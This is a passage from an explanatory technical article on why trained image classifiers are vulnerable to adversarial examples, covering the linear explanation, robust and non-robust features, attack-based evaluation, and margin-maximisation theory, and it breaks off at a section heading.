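# How training makes neural networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, and whether steering training can prevent it

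## Learned functions, intended functions and adversarial examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Most research on this subject uses image classifiers, which take in the brightness values of an image and output a score for each class, such as cat, frog or truck. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. A training algorithm sets the weights from labelled examples, and the trained network can label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly. But it can mislabel a photograph that someone has deliberately altered by an amount too small for a person to notice. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example.

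RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack tests, lists an ordinarily trained network that correctly labels 94.78% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker can shift each brightness value in an image by up to about 3% of its range.

The intended function is the input-output behaviour the designers want, including on inputs outside the training data. The learned function is the trained network's actual input-output behaviour. The two functions mostly agree on ordinary photographs. Adversarial examples are inputs very close to ordinary photographs on which the two functions disagree.

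### How training works, and what it leaves open

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy: convert the scores into probabilities, take the probability p of the correct class, and charge −log p. A confident correct answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Gradient descent then lowers the average loss over the training examples in many small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, meaning how fast the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes the update as

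θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η ∇L(θ(t−1))

where θ is the full list of weights, L the average loss and η the step size. Engineers usually save copies of the weights along the way. Each copy is a checkpoint, and a series of checkpoints makes it possible to see when in training a given behaviour appeared.

The loss depends only on a finite set of training examples. Networks often have far more weights than training examples, and Vardi notes that many different solutions then fit the training data well, though most of them do badly on new data.

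Very different functions can fit the same training data. Suppose two pixels, a and b, have the same brightness in every training image, and the intended score is that shared brightness. The functions ½a + ½b and 10a − 9b both fit perfectly, and no test on images where a and b are equal can tell them apart. But if a rises by 0.03 and b falls by 0.03, the first score stays the same and the second rises by 0.57. Which function training produces depends on the algorithm, whose tendency to favour some solutions over others is called its implicit bias.

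The usual safeguard is a test set of labelled images that the training algorithm never used. But test images normally come from the same source as the training images, so in the toy case a and b would be equal in the test set too.

### Norms, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example relative to an image x that the network correctly assigns to class c. The adversarial example is a valid image z, at a distance of at most ε from x, for which the network gives some other class the highest score. The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, and it is meaningful only for a specified measure of distance.

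The size of a change to an input is usually measured with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest amount by which any single input value changes. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An l-infinity limit lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an l2 limit also permits larger changes to a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, the common l-infinity limit is 8/255. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so each value may change by up to eight steps. Croce and Hein also test at 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and at 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

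These budgets roughly capture which changes would leave a person's label the same. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity and leave fuller notions of similarity to later research. They also show that a budget can be too large, since an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half of its range can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

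Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget.

### The discovery and the linear explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a numerical optimiser to search for small changes to photographs that would alter a network's answer, and found changes too small for people to see. Such changes made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label quite different photographs "ostrich". The altered images often also misled networks with different architectures or training images, so the effect was hard to attribute to the quirks of any one network.

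In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. Early guesses had instead attributed the vulnerability to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

The arithmetic is simple. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 input values. Let a classifier multiply each value by a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and add up the results. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.0314, raises every input whose weight is positive and lowers every input whose weight is negative. Each input contributes only about 0.0003 to the score, but all the contributions have the same sign:

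0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

The score has moved by 0.96 although no input has moved by more than 0.032. If the score is the log-odds of one class against another, as in logistic regression, the same change in the opposite direction lowers a 70% confidence to 47% and flips the answer. If the inputs instead change by random noise, with the same size but a random sign for each input, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by only about 0.017.

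Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on digits attacked with ε at 0.25. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but the digits are nearly black and white, so people still read them easily.

The same reasoning extends to any network whose loss has a gradient. Write g₁, g₂, …, gₙ for the rates at which the loss changes with each of the n input values. For a small change δ,

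L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An l-infinity budget lets the attacker choose each δᵢ freely between −ε and +ε. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, so each term contributes ε|gᵢ|. The loss therefore rises by about

ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

which is ε times the l1 norm of the gradient (the l1 norm is the sum of absolute values). This is the first-order damage. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove the general version, in which an l2 attack raises the loss by about ε times the l2 norm of the gradient. The two-pixel functions above differ in just this way. Their weights have l1 norms of 1 and 19, so a budget of 0.03 can move the first score by at most 0.03 and the second by 0.57.

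The original argument assumes weights of fixed size, which makes the damage grow in proportion to the number of inputs, n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this by noting that standard practice starts a neuron's weights at a size of roughly 1/√n, so the damage at the start of training grows like √n instead. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training unless they regularised strongly by penalising large gradients.

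The formula also suggests an attack. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and shifts each input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues used it at ε = 0.25 against a more complex network trained on MNIST. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village that looks convincing on natural data but is exposed as a fake on other inputs.

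Researchers still dispute how linear deep networks are. Many consist of a great number of flat pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path to an adversarial image crosses many of these pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. That contradicts the claim that the network is a single linear function around each image. The pieces could still have similar slopes, however, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient size tracked measured vulnerability closely, which suggests that the first-order term accounts for most of the vulnerability. The formula seems to explain why so much damage is possible, but an attacker who takes more than one step can usually do more.

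### Measuring robustness by attack

Nobody can check every image within the budget, so researchers measure robust accuracy by attacking the network. As the security researcher Nicholas Carlini explains in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, an attack is similar to training, except that it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it.

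The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, moves any input value that is more than ε from the original back to within ε, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran attacks of increasing strength on a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on inputs attacked afresh at each step. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step sign attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

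Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that image, while a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. In a few cases, a mathematical proof gives a lower limit too. Croce and Hein's survey includes an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their attacks reduced its measured accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. Proofs this tight are unusual, and at the time of the survey, provable defences for CIFAR-10 performed much worse than adversarial training at large budgets.

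Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluation would depend less on the skill and patience of the evaluator. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning:

- two versions of PGD that shorten their own steps when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that ignores the overall scale of the scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all

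An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published networks without random components and, for all but one, found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For one MNIST defence, robust accuracy fell from the reported 64.25% to zero.

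Some of those errors came from weak attacks, but a more misleading cause is a gradient that carries no information. When a network gives the correct class a probability so near 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the computed gradient of the cross-entropy is exactly zero, so PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein show this on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Their cross-entropy attack only reduced its accuracy to 79.67%, which made it look almost perfectly robust, but their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the network's answers. The problem can arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same zero gradients in networks trained on voting data and traces them to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

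Other defences disrupt the gradient by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on operations without a usable derivative, on randomness, or on computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. They used smooth approximations where there was no usable derivative, averaged over the randomness and rewrote the long computations. These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

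They also listed five results that can be a sign of uninformative gradients: one-step attacks beat many-step attacks, attackers without access to gradients beat those who have it, attacks with an unlimited budget sometimes fail, random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, and a larger budget does no more damage. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not rely on uninformative gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reject this inference in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some defences that do rely on them show none of the signs.

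Researchers can also miss obvious signs that an attack is faulty. Carlini describes a defence from a top security conference that was 92% accurate on unmodified images. Its accuracy rose to 100% under its designers' own attack, which was run on a subset of the images. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack minimised the quantity it had been maximising, and accuracy fell to 5%.

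A common precaution is to run the attack for more steps and see whether robust accuracy falls. In *MemLoss* (2025), going from 40 to 1,000 steps of PGD lowers it only from 52.23% to 52.10%. This is somewhat reassuring, but Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often stops improving well short of the worst case. AutoAttack at 8/255 was still a standard test in 2026, as in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), but its inventors proposed it as a minimum test. RobustBench separately lists the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has reached. One entry scores 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% once the attacker adds adversarial images made on a related network.

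The best entry on that leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The network with ordinary training does slightly better on clean images but scores zero under attack. So some kinds of training can find functions much closer to the intended one. The remaining questions are what in ordinary training produces the weakness, and which changes to training remove it rather than merely hide it from the attack.

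## Predictive but fragile patterns in the training data

The linear explanation shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but not why training gives so much weight to patterns that tiny changes can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that these patterns get this weight because they predict the label. Ordinary training only lowers the loss, and any predictive pattern helps, whether or not a person can see it. If a faint texture is common in photographs of cats, it can be as useful as a tail or a pair of ears. On this view, the network has learned a real pattern in the data, and the attacker's change reverses that pattern in the image.

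### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. They work with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its average square is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over the whole data distribution, and the largest ρ for which this holds measures how useful the feature is. A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every input:

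E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

They then treat a classifier as a weighted sum of features whose sign gives the predicted label. In the simplest version, the training loss falls as the sum agrees more closely with the correct label. Only a feature's usefulness, ρ, affects that loss, so ordinary training does not favor a robust feature over an equally useful fragile one. Adversarial training instead uses the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget, so relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse increases the loss.

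Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centred phenomenon because people choose how much an attack may change an image, and nothing in the labelled images indicates that an animal's tail is better evidence of its class than its texture.

### Tasks in which accuracy depends on fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already worked out a simple case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label.

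Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but their average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when noise moves it more than three standard deviations toward the wrong label, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time.

Now let an attacker change each feature by up to 0.06. Shifting every weak feature against the label moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same attack moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94 at worst, which leaves its sign alone. The definitions above give these values:

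| Feature | Agreement with the label | Agreement after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of all weak features, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average is the most useful feature in the table and also the most fragile.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this example, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ (δ is now an error rate) has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the other class, so an attacked input with a correct strong feature is indistinguishable from an ordinary input of the other class with a wrong one. Such ordinary inputs make up 5% of that class, and a classifier that follows the strong feature gets them wrong. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can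 therefore follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of them, and on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs that look the same. Those are the 95% of attacked inputs whose strong feature is correct, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

They also show that when η is slightly larger (at least 0.04 for 10,000 weak features), training a standard linear classifier on this task to minimise the ordinary loss gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Minimising the adversarial loss instead gives 95% for both, because the classifier then relies on the strong feature alone.

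The trade-off arises only because the strong feature is sometimes wrong. If it were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be both accurate and robust. People seem to recognise photographs both accurately and robustly, which suggests that real images contain more reliable robust features than this model does. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines also use fragile features. They add that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, existing networks may still rely on fragile features for their accuracy.

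A single fragile feature can be enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that follow normal distributions with different means. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by the difference between the means divided by the variance. Suppose one direction has class means at ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a second has means at ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The classifier gives the second direction 40 times the weight of the first, because the classes differ there by a small but very consistent amount. Its accuracy is 98.7% on clean inputs, but an adversarial l2 change of 0.2 cuts that to about 9%. A classifier that used only the first direction would be right 84% of the time on clean inputs and 79% under the same attack. In their analysis, adversarial training acts as if every direction were noisier than it is, which reduces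 the weight on the second direction.

### Retraining on altered images

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first tested whether ordinary training yields a robust network when the training images contain few fragile features. They could not directly delete features from a photograph, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. That network computes its scores from the numbers in the last layer before its output, and these should mostly be robust features.

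For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent until the robust network's last-layer values for it nearly matched those for x. They gave the altered image x's label. The features that the robust network uses then matched the label, while everything else was left over from the random starting image and should carry no information about the label. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way, using an ordinarily trained network in place of the robust one.

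| How the network was trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

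With an l2 budget of 0.5, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each brightness value by only about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps changed the result by at most two percentage points, so a weak attack probably does not explain the gain. The network trained on robust-filtered images saw no attacks during training, yet it gained some robustness with the same optimiser and loss that give zero robustness on the original images. At the larger budget, however, its robust accuracy was less than a third of the filter network's.

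The experiment that made the paper famous ran in the other direction and tested whether fragile features are enough on their own:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and run PGD within an l2 budget of 0.5, so that the network assigns the image to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, the result is a normal photograph with the wrong label.
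4. Train a new network on these images and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

With random target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In the fixed-target version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". The visible content of these images consistently predicts the wrong class, so a network that had learned from visible shapes would call the test cats deer. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed targets.

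This also suggests why adversarial examples fool networks that the attacker never used. If networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, an attack that reverses those features should work on all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images and found that attacks on the original network more often fooled the architectures with higher test accuracy.

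The fixed-target result of 43.7% is more reliable evidence than the random-target result. An attack can also push visible features slightly towards the target, and when labels are random, even a slight push gives a new network something robust to learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the random-target images using only provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% on the normal test set. On the fixed-target images, the same method reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing.

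Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested instead that the new network might be copying the old one, since the labels match the old network's answers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the result holds across architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. They argued that if it is copying features, those features must be useful, or the new network would do badly on real images.

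### Attacks that use no predictive feature

If every adversarial example reversed a useful feature, a network could only become robust by giving up useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that many adversarial examples do nothing of the kind. He attacked one network while also requiring that ten others, trained on the same task from different starting weights, still give the correct answer. If f is the attacked network, t the target class and y the true class, the attack minimises

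L(f, x, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the other networks fᵢ

At the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, this attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as plain PGD at 99.6%. But its images fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for plain PGD.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of image. A new network trained on the plain PGD images had a test accuracy of 23.7%. One trained on the non-transferring images had an accuracy of 2.5%, and 75.9% of its answers were the next class in the list, which is what a network would learn from the visible content of the training images. These attacks had exploited quirks of one network and contained nothing a new network could use. This result counts against Wallace's explanation, since these labels also match the old network's answers, yet training on them did not reproduce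 that network.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features in the data. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule separates black from white and withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He trained a deep network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data. Fitting the wrong labels later made it fragile by forcing it to draw sharp boundaries around individual images.

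Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They claim that some do, so fixing the quirks of individual networks will not be enough. Nakkiran's non-transferring attack is evidence that even a network stripped of fragile features could be easy to fool.

How often does an ordinary attack rely on each weakness? Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated this by training four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights. They measured how far each successful attack moved the copies' average output, relative to the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the copies respond as if the image had changed class. A value near 0 means that the attack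 has found a weakness peculiar to one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. For an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 they found:

| l-infinity budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks with a value below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Bugs dominate at the smallest budget and almost disappear at the largest. But the table includes only what PGD found, and PGD follows the gradient, which seems to lead mostly to predictive features once the budget is big enough to reverse them. Any bug within 1/255 of an image is also within 8/255 of it, and Nakkiran's attack succeeded almost every time at 8/255. The 0.2% therefore reflects how PGD searches and is little guide to how many bugs exist. Crawford and colleagues also caution that the two kinds lie on a continuum and that their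 measure assumes networks with different starting weights learn similar features.

They then repeated the original filtering experiment, and the results were much less encouraging at larger perturbation budgets. Ordinary training on the robust-filtered images gave 84.5% clean accuracy and 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255. At 8/255, under 100 steps of PGD aimed at a chosen class, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used to filter the images. The network trained on images filtered through an ordinary network also scored 2.0%.

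Crawford and colleagues found that filtering left more than bugs for attacks to exploit, because ordinary training found fragile features again in images meant to contain few of them. At 8/255, more than 90% of successful attacks on the new network noticeably changed the outputs of its copies, so most of them exploited features that the copies shared. When they used the new network itself as a filter, the resulting images looked much more like those from an ordinary network than those from a robust one.

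The two-pixel functions from the linear explanation show how this can happen, since they agree on all the data but only one is fragile. Nakkiran objected to the definition of non-robust features because for every robust feature there is a fragile one that agrees with it on all the data. By that definition, every dataset has non-robust features, and no filter can remove them all, because the fragility lies in how the network computes the feature. The fixed-target experiment still shows that networks learn fragile features that work on new images, but the robust-filtered dataset is poor evidence that the data alone determine which features a network learns.

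### Natural and biomedical images

Fragile features may also cause errors when nobody is attacking. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. In pairs of ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, the ordinary network was wrong and the adversarially trained one right on roughly 4% to 5% of images. They attribute these errors to fine detail that misleads the ordinary network. Blurring away fine detail corrected up to 31.8% of these errors in the ordinary ResNet-50, but it also reduced that network's accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on images that both networks had originally classified correctly.

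Zhang and colleagues selected the images because the ordinary network got them wrong, so any alteration could only raise its accuracy on them. Two ordinarily trained networks would also disagree on some images, but they did not compare two such networks, so it is unclear how much of the 4% to 5% is routine disagreement. When they cropped 2% off the edges, 738 of the 2,140 affected images were no longer affected, and 873 others became affected. When they transplanted the fine detail of an affected image onto another photograph, the wrong answer carried over only 0.17% of the time. A feature that predicts a class across the dataset should carry over more often, so the errors may be closer to Nakkiran's bugs than to the useful features of Ilyas and colleagues.

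The evidence from medicine is closer to the original claim. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images, with attacks of up to 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally. Networks trained only on the relabelled images reached 59.24% on a tissue-slide task where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on a pneumonia task where guessing gives 50%. All five results were well above chance. But Goh's objection applies because the targets were random, so some of this accuracy may come from robust features.

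Mouton and colleagues also tested networks on images with added noise, blur, compression and similar damage. On the tissue slides, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 24.89%, while an adversarially trained network's fell only to 45.78%. On retinal scans, the figures were 27.72% and 60.90%. The robust networks did better on four of the five tasks, though they were somewhat less accurate on clean images. So relying on fragile features can cause errors even without an attacker, for example when a hospital uses a different scanner. However, the damage was artificial, and training the ordinary networks on damaged images might have narrowed the gap.

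### Whether more or better data would be enough

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, more data does not reduce the fragility, because the weak features predict the label and a classifier with perfect knowledge of the distribution would still use them. But some fragility comes from having too few examples, which can shrink as the dataset grows.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) proposed a model of this kind. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier in this model, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows like √d, where d is the number of input values.

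An example shows how such a gap can arise. Each input has 10,000 values. Each value is the +1 or −1 that a hidden pattern assigns to its position, multiplied by the label, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 3. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results and uses the average as its weights.

A classifier trained on one example has weights that are mostly noise. This hardly matters on clean inputs, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in a new input and the two mostly cancel. The score for the correct class averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 950, so the classifier is almost always right. But an attacker who may change each input value by 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, and in that sum the noise adds up instead of cancelling. The score drops by about 12,600, which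 is enough to flip nearly every answer.

With ten examples, much of the noise in the weights averages out. The sum of the absolute weights falls to about 11,400 and the damage to about 5,700, so the score stays positive on nearly every input. In general, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the variance of the noise. One example is still enough for high clean accuracy if that variance is well below √d, so the gap between the number of examples needed for robustness and for clean accuracy can grow like √d.

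More data works here because the model assumes that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, and that the fragile part of the weights is an estimation error that predicts nothing about new inputs. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a new network could not learn anything from attacks on such errors, so the model cannot explain their relabelling results. It fits Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks better. Ilyas and colleagues also see no conflict between the two accounts, because a learner that must ignore fragile features gets less information from each example and so should need more examples.

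*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) argues that even with plenty of data, a robust classifier may be too hard to compute. As Ilyas and colleagues summarize it, the paper's construction adds to each input a faint signal that encodes the true label. An ordinary learner uses the signal to achieve perfect accuracy on clean inputs. But an attacker can erase or reverse the signal, so a robust learner has to solve the task without it.

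The argument requires that remaining task to be solvable in principle, but not by any practical algorithm. The fixed-target experiment suggests that natural images may well contain something like the faint signal. The hardness assumption is more doubtful, because adversarial training already finds networks with considerable robustness on CIFAR-10. That success is also evidence against the strongest geometric arguments, which show that for some data distributions every possible classifier must have a decision boundary close to many inputs. Computational hardness could still explain part of the remaining gap between robust and clean accuracy, but a constructed task cannot establish that for photographs.

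Better data would have prevented the failure in Nakkiran's black and white images, because the network became fragile by fitting wrong labels. For photographs, the best-known attempt to clean the features themselves is the robust-filtered dataset, but building it requires an adversarially trained network, and training on it gives almost no protection at 8/255. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a simple two-class distribution on which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and at least one is also perfectly robust, yet training with any standard loss leads to a fragile one. Collecting more examples from that distribution would not help, because the robust and fragile classifiers agree on all of them, so the training method determines which one results.

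## Why gradient descent settles on fragile solutions

Gradient descent may miss robust functions that fit the training data because of simplicity bias, its tendency to find simple rules even when more complicated rules fit just as well. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) cites *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) as linking this tendency to poor robustness. But "simple" can mean many things, and later theorems replace the word with exact statements about the weights that training reaches.

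The following example shows how a simple rule can be accurate but fragile. Suppose every input is one of 100 fixed points, called centres, in 10,000 dimensions. Half belong to a positive class and half to a negative class. Each centre has length 100, and any two are at right angles, so they are about 141 apart. A classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest centre withstands any change shorter than half that distance, about 71. No classifier can do better, because the point halfway between a positive and a negative centre can be assigned to only one class.

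A linear rule also classifies all 100 centres correctly. Its weights, u, are the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. The rule labels an input x positive if u·x, the sum of the products of matching values in u and x, is above zero. At a positive centre this score is 10,000, because every other centre is at right angles to it and contributes nothing. But u has length 1,000, so moving the input by 10 in the opposite direction to u reduces the score to zero. If that change is spread evenly, each input value changes by only 0.1, compared with a typical value of 1.

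u·x is a useful non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define the term. The data also contain robust features, which are the positions of the individual centres. A neural network could use these instead, so if it does not, that is a result of training.

### Margin maximisation

Most of the theorems concern two-layer ReLU networks. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum w·x of the input x, adds a constant b called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The second layer multiplies each neuron's output by a weight v and adds the products to give a score N(x), whose sign is the network's answer.

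Such a network is homogeneous, which means that scaling all its weights by the same factor scales every score by a fixed power of that factor. Here, doubling the weights multiplies every score by four. The network's answers therefore depend only on the direction of the full weight vector θ.

Once the network classifies every training example correctly, longer weights always lower the loss further. The weights grow without limit, so the question is which direction they settle in. As Vardi explains, Lyu and Li and also Ji and Telgarsky answered this for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the loss gets low enough, the direction approaches a stationary point of this problem:

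minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. Making the weights as small as possible while every example scores at least 1 is equivalent to maximizing the lowest score for weights of a given size. The margin in these theorems is the ratio of score to weight size. The lowest scores matter most because the loss shrinks exponentially as the score rises. An example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as one with a score of 20.

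A stationary point satisfies these conditions, known as the KKT conditions:

θ = λ₁y₁∇N(x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇N(xₙ), where every λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless example i scores exactly 1

Here ∇N(xᵢ) is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. So the final weights combine contributions from the examples with the lowest scores. A stationary point need not be the global minimum, or even a local one.

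For a linear classifier, maximising this margin also puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the training points. That is no longer true for a network with two layers. Here are three networks that give every centre in the example a score of exactly +1 or −1:

| Network | Squared length of the weights | Change it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, each pointing along the sum of one class's centres | 0.28 | up to 10 |
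| One neuron per centre, no bias | 2 | up to 14 |
| One neuron per centre, with a bias that silences weak responses | 200 | at least 50 |

The middle column gives the smallest value possible after rescaling the two layers against each other, which doesn't change the function the network computes. The most fragile network has by far the smallest weights.

The last two rows follow a comparison in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022). If the neurons have no bias, an attacker can add a little of every negative centre to a positive input, and the small responses of the negative neurons add up. A bias of −1 keeps those neurons inactive until the input has moved a long way towards one of their centres, but it requires larger weights. In the paper's version, which has as many centres as dimensions, the network without biases fails at a change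 of length about 2.8. In 10,000 dimensions, the network with biases withstands any change shorter than 50.

### Why every stationary point is fragile

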